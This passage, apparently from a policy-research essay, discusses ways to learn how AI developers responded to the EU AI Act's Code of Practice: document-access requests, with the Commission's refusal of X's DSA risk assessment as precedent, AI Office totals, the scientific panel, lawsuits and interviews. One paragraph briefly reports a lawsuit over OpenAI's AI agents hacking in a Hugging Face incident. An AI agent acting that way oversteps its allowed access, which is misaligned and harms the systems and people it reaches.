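EU Regulation 1049/2001 gives the public a right to request documents held by the Commission, with exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. The closest precedent concerns the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Like the Code, the DSA makes large companies assess systemic risks and send a report to the Commission.

In September 2023 someone requested the risk assessment that X, formerly Twitter, had filed under the DSA. The Commission refused, and confirmed its refusal in June 2024. It argued that a general presumption against disclosure applied to documents in the file of a formal investigation, so it did not need to examine the report passage by passage. The requester complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

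The Ombudsman disagreed with the Commission in a recommendation of 3 November 2025. Because the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports eventually, the Ombudsman concluded that it was unreasonable to treat the entire content as secret. The Ombudsman recommended that the Commission assess the actual report, grant the widest access possible and explain any refusal to release specific passages, including those that X had redacted from the version it published in November 2024.

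The European Commission rejected the non-binding recommendation. It said early disclosure would bypass the DSA's rules on publication, force the Commission to decide which passages were dangerous to release, and damage its dialogue with platforms. It also argued that a general interest in transparency was not enough to override confidentiality.

The Commission would not release a document that the DSA required X to publish, so it is unlikely to release a Model Report, which the AI Act does not require anyone to publish. The Ombudsman's main argument, that the DSA requires publication, would not apply, and the Code asks only for a published summary under certain conditions. However, the Commission relied heavily on X being under formal investigation. That reason would not apply to a developer that is not under investigation, though the Commission could still invoke Article 78 and commercial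 interests.

A narrower request might be more successful. Even while defending its refusal, the Commission disclosed that X had submitted its report on 14 September 2023. Equivalent dates for AI developers would help establish when they responded to the Code. For example, if Anthropic's first filing with a category for harmful manipulation dated from August 2025, the seven-month delay before its public tiers would reflect when it published, not when it responded. The filing date alone would not show whether the category was there, but a list of each filing's section headings might.

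The AI Office could also publish totals. It already prepares overviews for other bodies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 it briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work and on technological developments, including incidents. The most useful totals would count changes, such as the number of companies that added a stated security goal to their frameworks after July 2025. Counting all frameworks with such a goal would show how common the practice is, but not how much change there is to explain. With perhaps a dozen relevant developers, the AI Office would have to choose its categories carefully, because a total of one can identify a company.

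The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, could make a more informed judgement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a majority of its members can issue an alert about a risky model, and a third can authorise a request for information. The European Commission notes that members have signed declarations of confidentiality, so they cannot pass on what they read. But the regulation on the panel, available on EUR-Lex, also calls for it to work transparently. It could publish a general conclusion about whether developers' testing has changed without describing any company's tests.

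Court records may reveal the most about individual decisions, as they did for the tobacco companies. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a suit over the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. If the case reaches discovery, it could produce internal messages about why OpenAI notified the AI Office and what it changed afterwards. But the court could dismiss the case or seal the documents, and even a successful suit can take years. Lawsuits also follow accidents, so they reveal much less about companies whose safeguards worked.

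Interviews are quicker. The people who wrote a framework know whether a colleague cited the Code, SB 53 or a competitor when proposing a new section. Former employees may be freer to say so, although many will have signed confidentiality agreements. Memories are unreliable and everyone involved has a reputation to protect, so a researcher would do best to ask about one decision with a known date and check the answer with somebody at the AI Office. An account is more credible when officials and the company agree on it, because officials may want to exaggerate their influence and companies may want to minimise it.
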